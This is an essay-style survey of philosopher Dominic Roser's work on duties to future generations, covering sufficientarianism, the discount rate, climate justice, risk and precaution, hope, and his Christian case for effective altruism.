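# Dominic Roser on future generations, effective altruism and existential risk

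## Climate justice and what is owed to future generations, 2006 to 2016

Dominic Roser is a philosopher and economist who has spent much of his career studying what people alive today owe to future generations. The University of Fribourg in Switzerland lists him as a senior researcher at its Interdisciplinary Institute of Ethics and Human Rights and a lecturer in its geosciences department. His fields include climate ethics, global justice, justice between generations, risk, human rights and the ethics of economic policy, and he also lists animal ethics and the risks of AI. He describes himself as a liberal political philosopher and a Christian, and therefore a slightly unlikely recruit to effective altruism, though he later co-wrote a Christian case for it.

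Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around that project. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority today. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the top priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Roser came to these ideas from climate change, where the usual questions are more modest ones about how much the present generation must do for its descendants and who should pay.

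One early problem Roser worked on was how to divide the emissions allowed under a global cap on greenhouse gases. In a 2006 article, whose abstract appears on the academic directory PhilPeople, he and the philosopher Lukas Meyer argued that people who emitted more than average in the past gain no right to go on doing so. In 2010 they argued that the developing world should get higher emission rights per person than the developed world. Their argument was prioritarian, meaning that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they applied a different principle to people who do not exist yet.

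### Enough, equal or most

In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) defend sufficientarianism between generations. This is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, not equal shares or the largest total.

Meyer and Roser start with the familiar levelling-down objection to equality. According to this objection, anyone who values equality for its own sake must think that a world where everybody is equally miserable is better in one respect than a world where some people flourish, although it is better for nobody. The British philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view avoids this problem because it gives extra weight to the worse off without treating the gap itself as bad. Meyer and Roser find this view plausible among contemporaries. Sufficientarians add a threshold. In the weak version, the extra weight shrinks as people get better off and reaches zero at the threshold,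 but large gains above it can still outweigh losses below it. In the strong version, which Meyer and Roser need, people below the threshold have absolute priority and no trade-off across it is allowed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy costs ten million poor people alive today 20 units of well-being each and gives ten billion comfortable future people a tenth of a unit each. The loss is 200 million units and the gain is a billion. Someone who maximises total well-being would adopt the policy. So would a prioritarian, unless they gave each unit for the poor at least five times as much weight. A strong sufficientarian would reject it no matter how many comfortable people benefited.

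The central argument, however, concerns identity. Suppose a government uses up exhaustible resources to raise living standards now. Over time the policy changes who has children with whom and when, so the people who inherit the depleted world would never have existed under a policy of conservation. As harm is ordinarily understood, an act harms people by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. By that standard, the government seems not to have harmed these people. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

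Meyer and Roser reply that an act can also harm people by causing them to fall below a threshold of well-being to which they have a claim. This test does not require comparing a life with non-existence, and they use it only where the ordinary notion of harm fails. Many readers will find its implications unsatisfying in one of Meyer and Roser's own examples. A woman has an illness that would give a child conceived now a slight handicap, but after three months' treatment she could conceive a different, healthy child. If the first child's life would be above the threshold, she does not owe it to that child to wait. She may still have a duty to wait, but it would rest on other people's interests.

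Meyer and Roser argue that the threshold should mean "enough" rather than equality. If it meant equality among future people, any level of misery would be acceptable as long as they all shared it. If it meant equality with the present, a generation living in poverty would have no duty to save so that its descendants could escape it. They also reject the priority view, because there may be so many future people that trivial gains to each of them would outweigh very heavy losses to the living. Maximising the total has the same problem and a worse one, Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are all good. The priority view also leads to this conclusion if merely possible people count. Meyer and Roser add that nobody can foresee the technologies and customs that will decide how well off remote generations are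 relative to one another, but one can estimate their basic needs with some confidence.

The main objection to any such threshold, which Meyer and Roser take from the philosopher Richard Arneson among others, is that it is arbitrary, since lifting one person very slightly across it can reverse the verdict on the whole outcome. In a footnote, they reply by distinguishing needs from wishes. If one person would be badly off without something that another merely wants and would be fine without, the need comes first, which suggests that some level of well-being does have special importance. They call this a sketch and admit that they would still have to show that it yields a substantial threshold with absolute priority. This is a large gap, since the needs argument explains why there might be a threshold but does little to show where it lies.

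Others have since worked on the gap. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* defends a threshold built from needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. *Why intergenerational sufficientarianism is not enough* (Heikkinen 2025) challenges the popular position that sufficiency is right between generations even if it is wrong among contemporaries, which is the split Meyer and Roser propose.

A short passage near the end of their chapter matters more for human extinction than anything before it. Duties of justice to future people, they write, cannot explain the concern that there be future people at all. Nor can they explain the wish that later people keep a particular way of life, or live well above the threshold. Meyer and Roser allow that there may be other duties covering these things and leave them for another occasion. It follows that a catastrophe which left survivors in misery would be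 an injustice to those survivors, while an end to childbearing would wrong none of the people who never came to exist. (Killing everyone now alive would wrong them, of course.)

### The discount rate

Economists tend to weigh the future using a single number, the discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. At a rate *r*, damage *D* that occurs in *t* years has a present value of *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. For example, damage of 1,000,000 dollars in 100 years has a present value of about 249,000 dollars at 1.4% a year, but only about 4,700 dollars at 5.5%. An economist who uses the lower rate would therefore spend about fifty times as much to prevent the same damage as one who uses the higher rate.

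Those rates apply to money, whereas Roser's *The Discount Rate* (2009) deals only with the rate for utility, meaning well-being itself. There are further, less controversial reasons to discount money, above all that future people will probably be richer. The rate for utility is usually between 0% and 3%, and even rates in that range have drastic effects. At 3%, a climate catastrophe that wipes out half of global welfare 200 years from now counts today for about 0.3% of its size. Roser attributes the dispute between the economists William Nordhaus, who warned against costly climate action, and Nicholas Stern, who wanted it urgently, mainly to their choice of rate.

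Roser thinks it is hard to justify giving people's well-being less weight because they live later, but he does not simply side with Stern in arguing for a rate near zero. He thinks the whole debate is misguided. In a standard argument against low rates, the economist Partha Dasgupta calculates that Stern's rate, put into a model of optimal growth, would oblige a society to save 97.5% of its output, when the United Kingdom was saving about 15%. And if humanity lasts indefinitely, the smallest gain to each of endlessly many descendants could justify the largest sacrifice now. Roser agrees that these results are absurd, but they follow from combining equal weight for future well-being with the goal of maximising the sum, and he rejects that goal.

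Roser instead proposes a threshold. The living must leave their descendants a certain level of well-being, whatever the effect on total well-being. If they have done so, they have no duty to adopt a further policy, even one that would bring huge future benefits for a small present sacrifice. If they have not, they may have to make large sacrifices for slight improvements. Roser's view involves no discount rate, not even a rate of zero, because it does not require adding up well-being across generations.

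Arithmetic that looks just like discounting still has a use in comparing ways to meet an obligation to future generations. Suppose a climate measure takes 5 units of well-being from people today and provides 100 units in a century, a return of about 3% a year. If some other investment returns 3.3%, the present generation could provide the same 100 units by giving up about 4, and should do that instead. The comparison doesn't change how much the generation owes. If the best alternative returns only 2.9%, the climate measure requires less sacrifice, but Roser says the generation is "not necessarily" obliged to adopt it, because it may already have done all it owes. He would have economists fix a target, such as a temperature limit, and then look for the cheapest way to meet it.

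This dissolves the puzzle neatly, but it depends on several assumptions. The opportunity-cost argument works only if a medical advance or a richer economy can substitute for a stable climate, which Roser grants the economists for the sake of argument. He sets uncertainty aside completely. He also concedes that most moral theories that reject utilitarianism still permit some trade-offs, possibly even among rights, and that any trade-off between generations requires a discount rate. So only someone who accepts a fairly strict threshold can do without a discount rate, and Meyer and Roser had left that part of the theory as a sketch.

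### *Climate Justice: An Introduction*

Roser worked these arguments into a textbook with the philosopher Christian Seidel. It came out in German in 2013, followed by a second edition in 2015 and a revised and expanded English edition in 2016. The English edition, published by Routledge, has 21 chapters in four parts. Seidel was mainly responsible for the parts on whether to act and on global justice, and Roser for those on future generations and on politics.

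Roser and Seidel open the book by asking whether the present generation has to do anything about climate change. They consider reasons for doubt, including the non-identity problem and the idea that people could adapt to a warmer world or engineer the climate, and conclude that there is a duty to cut emissions. They then ask how much to do, with a chapter each on leaving descendants as much as we have, more, or enough. They answer that the living owe at least enough, which they now spell out as the protection of human rights, and perhaps equality as well. They are less definite about equality than Meyer and Roser were in 2009. Uncertainty, which brings in the precautionary principle, and global inequality both lead them to favour more ambitious climate policy.

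Then comes the bill, and five rival principles for sharing it:

- Grandfathering: those who have emitted most so far keep the largest shares.
- Polluter pays: those who caused the problem bear the cost.
- Beneficiary pays: the cost falls on those who gained from the emissions, whoever did the emitting.
- Ability to pay: the rich carry more because they can.
- Emissions egalitarianism: everyone gets the same emissions per head.

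Roser and Seidel combine the "polluter pays" and "ability to pay" principles, and they want to settle climate burdens together with other questions of global justice instead of dividing up emissions in isolation. Combining the two principles has some appeal because many past polluters are dead and some present ones are poor, so a rule based only on who caused the problem would leave part of the burden with no one able to bear it.

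The last part turns to politics and covers what to do when others fail to comply, how to weigh population, technology and affluence as ways of cutting emissions, whether emissions trading is a modern sale of indulgences, and how democracies should decide.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. One objected that its "we" sometimes means the whole present generation and sometimes only the sort of people who hike in the Alps and wonder about flying to Spain for a short holiday. The reviewer blamed the field for this more than the two authors, and noted that such brief arguments are bound to be open to objections.

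A more substantive worry concerns non-compliance. Non-ideal theory is the study of what justice requires when many people will not do their share. Roser and Sabine Hohl had argued in 2011 that countries willing to act have a reason to make up for those that refuse, because otherwise climate change will violate human rights. Roser and Seidel agree, arguing that it is unfair to give the willing extra work but worse to let third parties suffer great harm. Brandstedt (2017), in *Non-Ideal Climate Justice*, a review of this book and two others, points out that asking the willing to do more than their share could lead some of them to stop doing even their share.

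### Working with limited willingness

In 2016 Roser was a research fellow in Oxford's programme on human rights for future generations, and he edited *Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* with Clare Heyward. The book aimed to make moral theory about the climate more applicable to political realities, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Dr. Dominic Roser publishes co-edited book on Climate Justice* (2016). His chapter, "Reducing Injustice within the Bounds of Motivation", takes as given that people are not very willing to make sacrifices. The task, in the words Brandstedt quotes, is "to choose the least unjust option within the bounds of motivation".

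In practice this means identifying the policies that people, as they are, would accept and choosing the best of them. Roser assumes that some of these are better than current policy. Some, such as energy efficiency, pay for themselves. Others bring benefits soon and at home, such as cleaner air and fewer respiratory diseases. He also considers nudges, techniques for correcting biased thinking, a simple index that would judge climate policy only by its effect on world poverty, and deferring the costs of climate action. A sufficiency standard permits deferral if later people still end up with enough, although it looks odd for a theory of duties to the future to make them pay for part of their own protection.

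None of this makes the remaining injustice acceptable. Roser calls the search for such strategies a weighty moral imperative because the world is unjust. Brandstedt finds most of the proposals promising, but notes that they were designed to be. He questions whether designing them is a philosopher's job. A philosopher who recommends whatever is politically feasible now is doing a policy analyst's work, and may stop asking how a series of individually fair deals can add up to an unfair whole. People's willingness to act also changes, so a generation that treats its present reluctance as a fixed limit might never find out what it could have brought itself to do.

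Some reformers want youth quotas in parliaments or more votes for the young, because older voters are numerous, turn out more and will not live to see the worst of climate change. Karnein and Roser (2015), in *Saving the Planet by Empowering the Young?*, are sceptical. They regard giving the young more power in order to get greener policy as rigging the electorate for an outcome, though they do not object to doing it for the sake of democratic legitimacy. They suggest that if a policy is seriously unjust to future people, a constitution should rule it out regardless of who votes.

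They also doubt that it would work. The average British member of parliament was about 50 and would die around 29 years before the average 25-year-old, which is a small difference next to the centuries of people still to come. Foreigners and animals have no vote either. All of these depend on voters who care about someone other than themselves, and Karnein and Roser worry that an appeal to the self-interest of the young could weaken that concern, as payment sometimes weakens people's willingness to do a thing for its own sake. The evidence on attitudes was mixed. Green parties drew more support from the young, but one review of the research found that older people, though less concerned about the environment, behaved better towards it. (All of it predates the school strikes for the climate that began in 2018.)

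Karnein and Roser found another reason for doubt in studies of risk, most of which suggested that people take fewer financial risks as they age. They count that caution in favour of the old because they hold that justice between generations is about avoiding terrible outcomes for later people, even if that means giving up a good chance of making them much better off.

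## Risk, precaution and hope, 2017 to 2020

Roser set uncertainty aside in his work on the discount rate. Climate policymakers have to deal with it, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause or how much damage that warming will do. Between 2017 and 2020, Roser wrote about how people should act when they do not know what will happen and whether they may still hope.

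### Risk, uncertainty and the precautionary principle

In decision theory, people face risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. They face uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only very imprecise ones. Rolling a fair die is the standard example of risk, and the spread of a new virus is a common example of uncertainty. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities seem to be textbook dice and coins.

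Many writers on climate policy use the distinction to decide when to apply the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before it is proved. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous activity.

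Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Some authors think this is cautious enough when probabilities are available, since a catastrophe is so bad that even a small chance of it counts heavily. Without probabilities, the calculation is impossible, and the precautionary principle is supposed to guide the decision instead. It often takes the form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

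Maximin is implausible as a rule for every decision, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out. Probabilities must be unavailable or very insecure. The decision-makers must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes considered must be realistic. Catriona McKinnon, another philosopher, makes a similar argument about climate catastrophe. She argues that precautions at worst waste money, while failing to take them could leave a planet on which people can barely survive. She thinks the second outcome is scientifically plausible even though nobody can give it a probability.

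Suppose, as an illustration, that a measure costs 10 and is certain to prevent a loss of 1,000. Without the measure, the expected loss is 1,000 times the probability that the loss occurs.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss without the measure | Choice when comparing expected losses | Choice when avoiding the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Do nothing | Pay 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | Do nothing | Pay 10 |
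| 1% | 10 | Either | Pay 10 |
| 5% | 50 | Pay 10 | Pay 10 |

The two rules disagree only when the loss is less than 1% likely. Someone who compares expected losses would then keep the money, while someone who avoids the worst case would pay, even if the measure cost 999.

If nobody can assign a probability, the first rule gives no answer, which is the main argument for switching to the second. But a very rough probability may be enough. Someone who can only put the probability of the loss between 2% and 20% already knows that both rules favour paying. The hard case is a range such as "between 0.1% and 5%", where the choice depends on how much weight one gives to a poor estimate.

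### The case against the distinction

In *The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction* (2017), Roser argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how policymakers should decide. He thinks one should use a probability estimate even when it is poor. He begins by asking what it means to "have" a probability, and distinguishes three senses of the word. An objective probability is a feature of the world, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays within the hour. An epistemic probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. A subjective probability is how confident a particular person is.

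Roser takes epistemic and subjective probabilities to be the relevant kinds, because policymakers have to act on their evidence and beliefs. Policymakers almost always have such probabilities, however weak the evidence, so uncertainty hardly ever occurs if it means having no probabilities at all.

A defender of the distinction can reply that such numbers are too poor to count, and that uncertainty means having no *well-grounded* probabilities. Roser accepts that uncertainty in this sense is common, including in climate policy, whereas on the first definition it almost never arises. But he denies that it calls for a different way of deciding. If weak probabilities are the best available, they should inform the decision. He compares someone who discards them to a pilot with poor eyesight who closes her eyes instead of using what little she can see.

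Roser also examines three ways of deciding without probabilities. The blog post *Risk and uncertainty* quotes these passages at length and largely agrees with him.

One is the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability. Wigley and Raper did this with emission scenarios in a 2001 article in *Science*, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had declined to say how likely each scenario was. But the probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the choices are "more than three degrees of warming" and "three degrees or less", each gets a probability of one half. If someone splits the second into "less than two" and "two to three", the probability of more than three degrees drops to a third without any new evidence about the climate.

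Maximin has a different problem. The worst possible outcome of every climate policy includes human extinction or something worse, so the rule, taken literally, cannot help anyone choose between policies. Its defenders therefore consider only realistic outcomes. But Roser argues that calling an outcome realistic means that the evidence gives it at least some minimal probability, since "realistic" is "just another word for 'not highly improbable'". Maximin then uses probabilities to select the outcomes and ignores them afterwards. Its recommendations also depend heavily on the cut-off. If it were 0.1% in the example above, a follower of maximin would pay up to 999 to prevent a loss with a probability of 0.11% and nothing to prevent one with a probability of 0.09%.

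The last option is to avoid choices with unknown probabilities. Many people would rather draw a lottery ticket from an urn in which half the tickets win than from one in which the share of winning tickets is unknown. But this preference seems much less sensible if only 1% of the tickets in the first urn win. Roser finds no good reason to avoid unknown probabilities in either case.

The philosopher David Resnik would dispute the argument about maximin. He says that a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable, because it fits with other knowledge or resembles past cases, and that people may take a threat seriously while thinking it all but impossible. But "all but impossible" is a judgement of probability, so his objection does little to weaken the argument.

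A more serious objection is that people put too much trust in weak probability estimates. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns of the "tuxedo fallacy", in which people treat the world as if it were a casino with known odds and gain an illusion of control. Analysts can attach a warning to a weak estimate when they enter it in a spreadsheet and still end up with a confident recommendation. Roser replies in a note that his argument leaves out how badly people handle probabilities and how scientists and policymakers misunderstand each other. Given these problems, a principle such as maximin might have better effects in practice. It would then be a useful rule of thumb, but not the real reason for precaution. This concession matters more than its place in a note suggests, because the paper is about policy and policymakers have these weaknesses.

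Researchers also sometimes make the opposite error and present lethal, well-documented risks as mere uncertainty, according to *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, which identifies seven ways of doing this in recent research on diesel particles. Roser can accept that the quality of a probability matters here and that lives often depend on it. He denies only that poor quality is a reason to discard a probability when there is nothing better.

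It is less clear that he can deal with gaps in people's judgements of likelihood. *Risk and uncertainty* argues that everybody knows something even about a new virus, since it is obviously more likely to kill between zero and a million people than over a trillion. That is true, but people who can rank those two outcomes may not be able to rank every pair. A later article, *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, drops the assumption that people can always say which of two outcomes is more likely. Someone might be sure that a loss is less likely than heads on a coin toss but have no view on whether its probability is above 1%. The advice to use the best available probability does not settle what this person should do.

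Roser's central argument does not depend on facts about the climate, his main example. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Roeser (2017) summarises Roser as believing that people should follow precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities, so the paper is not an attack on precaution. In the worked example, people might pay even when they know that the loss is only 0.5% likely.

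One can defend this without maximin. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, argues for giving worse outcomes more weight than better ones while still counting both. Simply doubling the weight of the loss in the example would make the measure worth its cost at any probability above 0.5% instead of 1%. Unlike maximin, this approach takes the cost of precautions into account.

### Rights as a basis for precaution

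In a 2020 chapter, "Don't Look Too Far: Rights as a Rationale for the Precautionary Principle", Roser turned to rights, rather than a lack of probabilities, to justify precaution. The chapter appeared in *Human Rights and 21st Century Challenges*, which he edited with Akande, Kuosmanen and others. The book uses human rights to examine armed conflict, poverty and the environment. Human rights were already central to Roser's climate work with Hohl and Seidel.

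Rights change the worked example because they limit which losses one may weigh against which gains. Suppose the cost of 10 is a slightly higher electricity bill for rich households, and the loss of 1,000 is the destruction of poor farmers' food and water. Comparing expected losses means measuring both in the same units and finding the point at which they are equal. But someone who thinks the farmers have a right to subsistence may deny that cheaper electricity can make up for violating it, even if a great many households benefit.

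In 2006 Martin Peterson offered a proof that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* relaxes his assumptions about both likelihood and value, and suggests that those about likelihood may not be the most important. This moves the dispute from probabilities to values, which may be the better focus.

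The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a well-known argument of this kind about climate change by the political theorist Simon Caney. He argues that unchecked climate change could lead to catastrophic violations of human rights, while strict emissions cuts would violate none, provided that the affluent bear the cost. The benefits of carrying on as before go almost entirely to the people taking the risk, but the danger falls largely on poor people whose basic rights already have little protection. Caney concludes that the affluent must cut emissions.

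His general idea would apply elsewhere, but the conclusion about climate depends on the facts. If deep cuts in emissions kept poor countries from getting electricity, the cuts would threaten human rights too, and the argument would be much weaker. According to the encyclopedia, the underlying principle is that people must treat any plausible violation as if it were certain, however unlikely. Roser's point about "realistic" outcomes applies again here, since somebody has to decide how improbable a violation must be before it stops being plausible.

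A right against every risk would also forbid far too much, since each car journey puts pedestrians in some danger and almost anything a government builds could one day injure somebody. Steigleder notes in *Risk and Rights* that a right against such risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that an ethics based on rights cannot treat them as generally harmless either. It is difficult to say which risks violate a right, and an appeal to human rights alone does not settle this.

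A further problem is that people who do not exist yet may seem to have no rights that anyone could violate. *Last Opportunities*, published in *Global Policy*, answers with the example of a parent who would need 25 years to save for a daughter's education. If she is likely to start university at 21, the parent has to begin saving before she is born. She has no rights then, but she will have them later, when it may be too late to respect them.

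Precaution based on rights still faces the non-identity problem, but Meyer and Roser's threshold account of harm offers a way round it. On this account, an act that leaves people below the threshold can violate their rights even if they would not otherwise have existed. With this account, precaution based on rights protects whoever will live in the future, but it gives no reason to ensure that future people exist.

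### Hope without optimism

Roser wrote two book chapters on hope in this period: "Hoping to Achieve the Sustainable Development Goals: For and Against" (2019), about the United Nations' 2030 targets on poverty, health and the environment, and "The Case for Climate Hope" (2020). In *Hope or fear in the face of climate change?* (2019), a short essay for a general audience written for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity, he separates what people should believe about the future from how they should act and what they should hope.

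Roser is fairly optimistic in his beliefs about the future. He thinks today's children will probably be better off than their parents, because living conditions have been improving for a long time and people pay too much attention to new threats. He gives no precise figure, saying only that this is more likely than not, and adds that a much worse future could still have a substantial probability.

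Roser argues that action should often depend on the bad possibilities. He imagines parents choosing between two equally expensive houses for their children. One is modest and solid, and the other is beautiful but has a fault with a less than 50% chance of making the stairs collapse. The beautiful house is better in the most likely case, yet he thinks the parents should obviously buy the modest one. He argues that the chance of horrific climate disruption is likewise high enough to call for emergency action, even if things will probably turn out well.

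The example shows that the most likely outcome is a poor guide to action, but it does not show that people should be more cautious than comparing expected losses would make them. If beauty is worth 10 and a collapse would be a loss of 1,000, parents who compare expected losses would also buy the modest house if the chance of collapse were above 1%. The example also fits Roser's 2017 argument, since these parents have a rough probability and are cautious anyway.

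Hope, as Roser understands it, means believing that a good outcome is possible and dwelling on that possibility. Unlike optimism, it does not require thinking the outcome is likely, so a pessimist about the climate can still be hopeful. In the 2017 paper, mere possibility was too weak a basis for choosing policies, but it can be enough for hope because hoping for something does not commit anyone to a policy.

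Roser gives two main reasons for hope. It is a comfort, "food for the human soul", and it seems more likely than despair to lead people to act. This may be true even when despair fits the facts better. For example, a castaway may have every reason to give up, and survive only by talking himself into hope.

The case against hope is that it can become an excuse. Roser quotes the activist Greta Thunberg, who told her audience that she wanted them to panic, not to be hopeful, and he has some sympathy with her. He complains that speakers at the end of climate conferences often talk about hope to distract people from disappointing results. He therefore requires people who hope to work for what they hope for and to face the probability that they will fail. This excludes the kind of hope offered in those speeches, but it does not show that hope makes people do more. The essay supports that empirical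 claim with the castaway example but cites no studies, and some people probably work harder when they are frightened.

The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf later defended climate hope in *Mobilizing Hope*. According to André's review of the book, *Climate Hope* (2022), Moellendorf looks for grounds for hope in mass movements, technological progress and a realistic utopia. These grounds depend on how climate politics and technology develop. Roser's definition of hope and his two conditions would apply to any goal, but Roser's call for emergency action depends on how likely climate disaster is. Worse news about the climate would strengthen that call but would not make hope unreasonable as long as success was still possible.

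## The Christian case for effective altruism, 2019 to 2026

In the late summer of 2019, Roser and the Swiss ethicist Markus Huppenbauer held a workshop in Fribourg on religious views of effective altruism. In a survey that year, 86% of the movement's members described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Religious people have run charities for centuries, but scholars had written almost nothing about religion and effective altruism. The workshop led to *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), an open-access volume by Roser, Huppenbauer and the philosopher Stefan Riedener. Huppenbauer died in 2020 before he could revise his talk, so Roser and Riedener published a translated transcript of it.

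The contributors disagree a good deal. Calvin Baker argues that, for a classical Indian Buddhist, improving global health is futile in the end, because the patients will die and be reborn into more lives full of suffering. David Manheim thinks Orthodox Jews cannot accept the whole framework of effective altruism but can use its findings when they apply religious law on charity. Kathryn Muyskens doubts that donations can end systemic injustice. Mara-Daria Cojocaru writes about kinds of love, Stefan Höschele about kinds of human relationship and Robert MacSwain about sainthood. Jakub Synowiec asks who counts as a neighbour, and Riedener asks whether a follower of Thomas Aquinas should work to prevent human extinction.

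One example in the introduction has aged badly. Roser and Riedener cite Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as evidence of the movement's influence, writing that he "became wealthy precisely in order to promote effective altruist aims". They repeated the example in an online version of *Effective Altruism and Religion* on 30 September 2022. FTX went bankrupt six weeks later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

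### Egyptian gold

The title of Roser's own chapter, "Effective Altruism as Egyptian Gold for Christians", comes from an image in Augustine of Hippo. In Exodus, the Israelites flee Egypt with gold and silver that they can later use to build a sanctuary. Augustine thought Christians should likewise take whatever is true from pagan writers and put it to better use. Roser wants Christians to treat effective altruism this way, as a tool for loving their neighbours well.

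He describes the movement by seven commitments its members typically share, and asks how far a Christian can accept each one.

| Commitment | What effective altruists do | Where Roser thinks Christians may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Devote significant resources to helping others | Hardly at all, though they worry more that giving in public corrupts the giver |
| Consequentialism | Focus heavily on outcomes | Rules, forgiveness and love also matter |
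| Welfarism | Focus on how well individuals' lives go, including plain things such as health | Worship, knowledge and relationships may matter apart from welfare |
| Impartiality | Count individuals equally whatever their sex, location, time of birth or species | Some priority for fellow believers, and for humans over animals |
| Effectiveness | Get as much good as possible from given resources | Hardly at all |
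| Truthseeking | Put effort into forming accurate beliefs, above all about what works | Wisdom may also be good in itself |
| Rationalism | Rely on evidence, numbers and awareness of bias instead of intuition or convention | Church teaching and the Holy Spirit are further sources of truth |

Three steps connect the commitments. First, effective altruists want to help others, and they understand helping as impartially improving outcomes for everyone's welfare, which covers the first four commitments. Second, if outcomes matter, it matters how much good each dollar or hour produces. Third, finding that out takes careful thought, and they consider rationalist methods the best way to do it. The second step needs only a weaker premise than the one Roser uses here. Anyone who gives outcomes *some* weight has a reason to care about effectiveness, as he says later in the chapter, so a Christian can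 join the argument at that step without being a consequentialist.

Roser's main claim is that Christians should move further towards each of the seven commitments than they do in practice. They need not hold any of them in its pure form, and most effective altruists do not either. He thinks weak motivation is usually what holds people back, so small differences between the Christian and the effective altruist ideal matter little in practice. He ends by thanking God for the movement.

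This lets him avoid much theology, but it only helps people who know roughly where they stand. Roser offers general arguments about human weakness but little evidence on how Christians actually give, think or vote. People who know only which direction to move also don't know when to stop. In a footnote, he recognises that the movement itself faces a version of this problem, because it has to hold together people who are twice as radical as the general public and people who are ten times as radical.

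### Rules and outcomes

Many theorists are wary of effective altruism because they reject utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total welfare. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes decide whether an act is right. Roser thinks rejecting utilitarianism is not a good reason to be wary, because every sensible moral view gives outcomes some weight. He believes Christians give outcomes too little weight, and he attributes this partly to the temptation of deontology, the view that rights, duties and rules matter in themselves, apart from their outcomes.

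Simple rules let people feel sure that they have done their duty. Jesus scolds the Pharisees for giving God a tenth of their garden herbs while neglecting justice. Deontology can also make morality easier by letting people treat helping strangers as admirable but optional, or failing to help as much less serious than doing harm. In Matthew 25, Jesus condemns people only for what they failed to do. Deontology can also feed a desire for revenge, whereas a consequentialist sees a point in punishment only if it does some good in future.

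This is a fair warning against complacency but a weaker argument for consequentialism. A rule may be correct even if people like it for selfish reasons. Reasoning about outcomes can be self-serving too, since anyone who wants to lie can usually think of some good the lie will do. Nor do Roser's biblical examples all point towards outcomes. The Pharisees neglect justice and the love of God, and when Jesus extends the commandment against murder to cover anger, he extends it to a state of mind. In the Christian economists' review of *Effective Altruism and Religion*, the reviewers, who agree with Roser's overall verdict, suggest that someone who hates the person next door might be a good effective altruist but could not be a good Christian.

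Roser's other argument, about rising stakes, is more original. Most sensible deontologists accept that outcomes may override a rule if enough is at stake. In recent decades, wealth, technology and data have greatly increased what ordinary people can achieve. Roser therefore expects outcomes to override rules "much more often than in the past", even for people whose moral theory has not changed.

Suppose a shopkeeper in 1800 believed that she must keep her promises unless breaking one would save a life. She might never have faced such a case. Her descendant can save a life every year by giving several thousand dollars to the right charity, but she can usually find the money by giving up a holiday, without breaking a promise. The new opportunities to save lives mostly require people to give up comforts. Roser's argument is therefore strong against the idea that generous giving is optional,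 but much weaker as a reason to lie, steal or break promises.

The distinction matters because of people like Bankman-Fried. A trader who believes that each extra million will save hundreds of lives can use the same reasoning to excuse fraud. Roser does not recommend this. But William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Theron Pummer had defined the project as doing the most good "without violating constraints", and Roser finds this too crude because it would rule out justified exceptions, such as the midwives in Exodus who lie to Pharaoh to help the Israelites. He is right about the midwives, but he admits that deontologists struggle to say exactly when a rule should give way, and a person with a great deal of money at stake is badly placed to judge.

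Roser explored the limits of consequentialism further in *Utilitarianism and Christian Theology* (2023), an encyclopaedia article he wrote with Vesa Hautala, an Orthodox Christian with a degree in theology. They point out that several early utilitarians were Christians. William Paley, whose 1785 textbook was influential at Cambridge, argued that people should promote general happiness because a benevolent God wants it. Jeremy Bentham's later and better-known tradition was secular.

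Forgiveness is one of the hardest things to fit into utilitarianism. To a utilitarian, acting wrongly means producing less welfare than one could have. This does not wrong any particular person, so nobody is in a position to forgive it. Hautala and Roser also cite Paul, who assumes there is something wrong with doing evil so that good may come. A utilitarian could reply that God foresees every consequence and commands whatever has the best results. Hautala and Roser consider this reply hard to refute and equally hard to support from scripture.

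In the 2022 chapter, Roser accepts two limits on consequentialism. Some biblical rules do not seem to rest on outcomes, and some outcomes may be God's responsibility, perhaps including how many people there should ever be. The first limit can change a decision, because if Christians recognise a right to subsistence, the basic needs of a few may take priority over the lesser needs of many, even when the reverse would produce more total welfare. This is close to the threshold that he and Meyer defended in 2009, but here it qualifies advice to pay more attention to results.

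### Ten times the good

Roser considers effectiveness "by far the biggest reason" why the movement matters to Christians. People can typically double or triple what they give, but by choosing better where to give, they can sometimes multiply the results by ten, a hundred or more. Someone who triples a gift of 1,000 dollars to an average charity does three times as much good. If she instead gives the original 1,000 dollars to a charity ten times as effective, she does ten times as much good at no extra cost. If she does both, she does thirty times as much.

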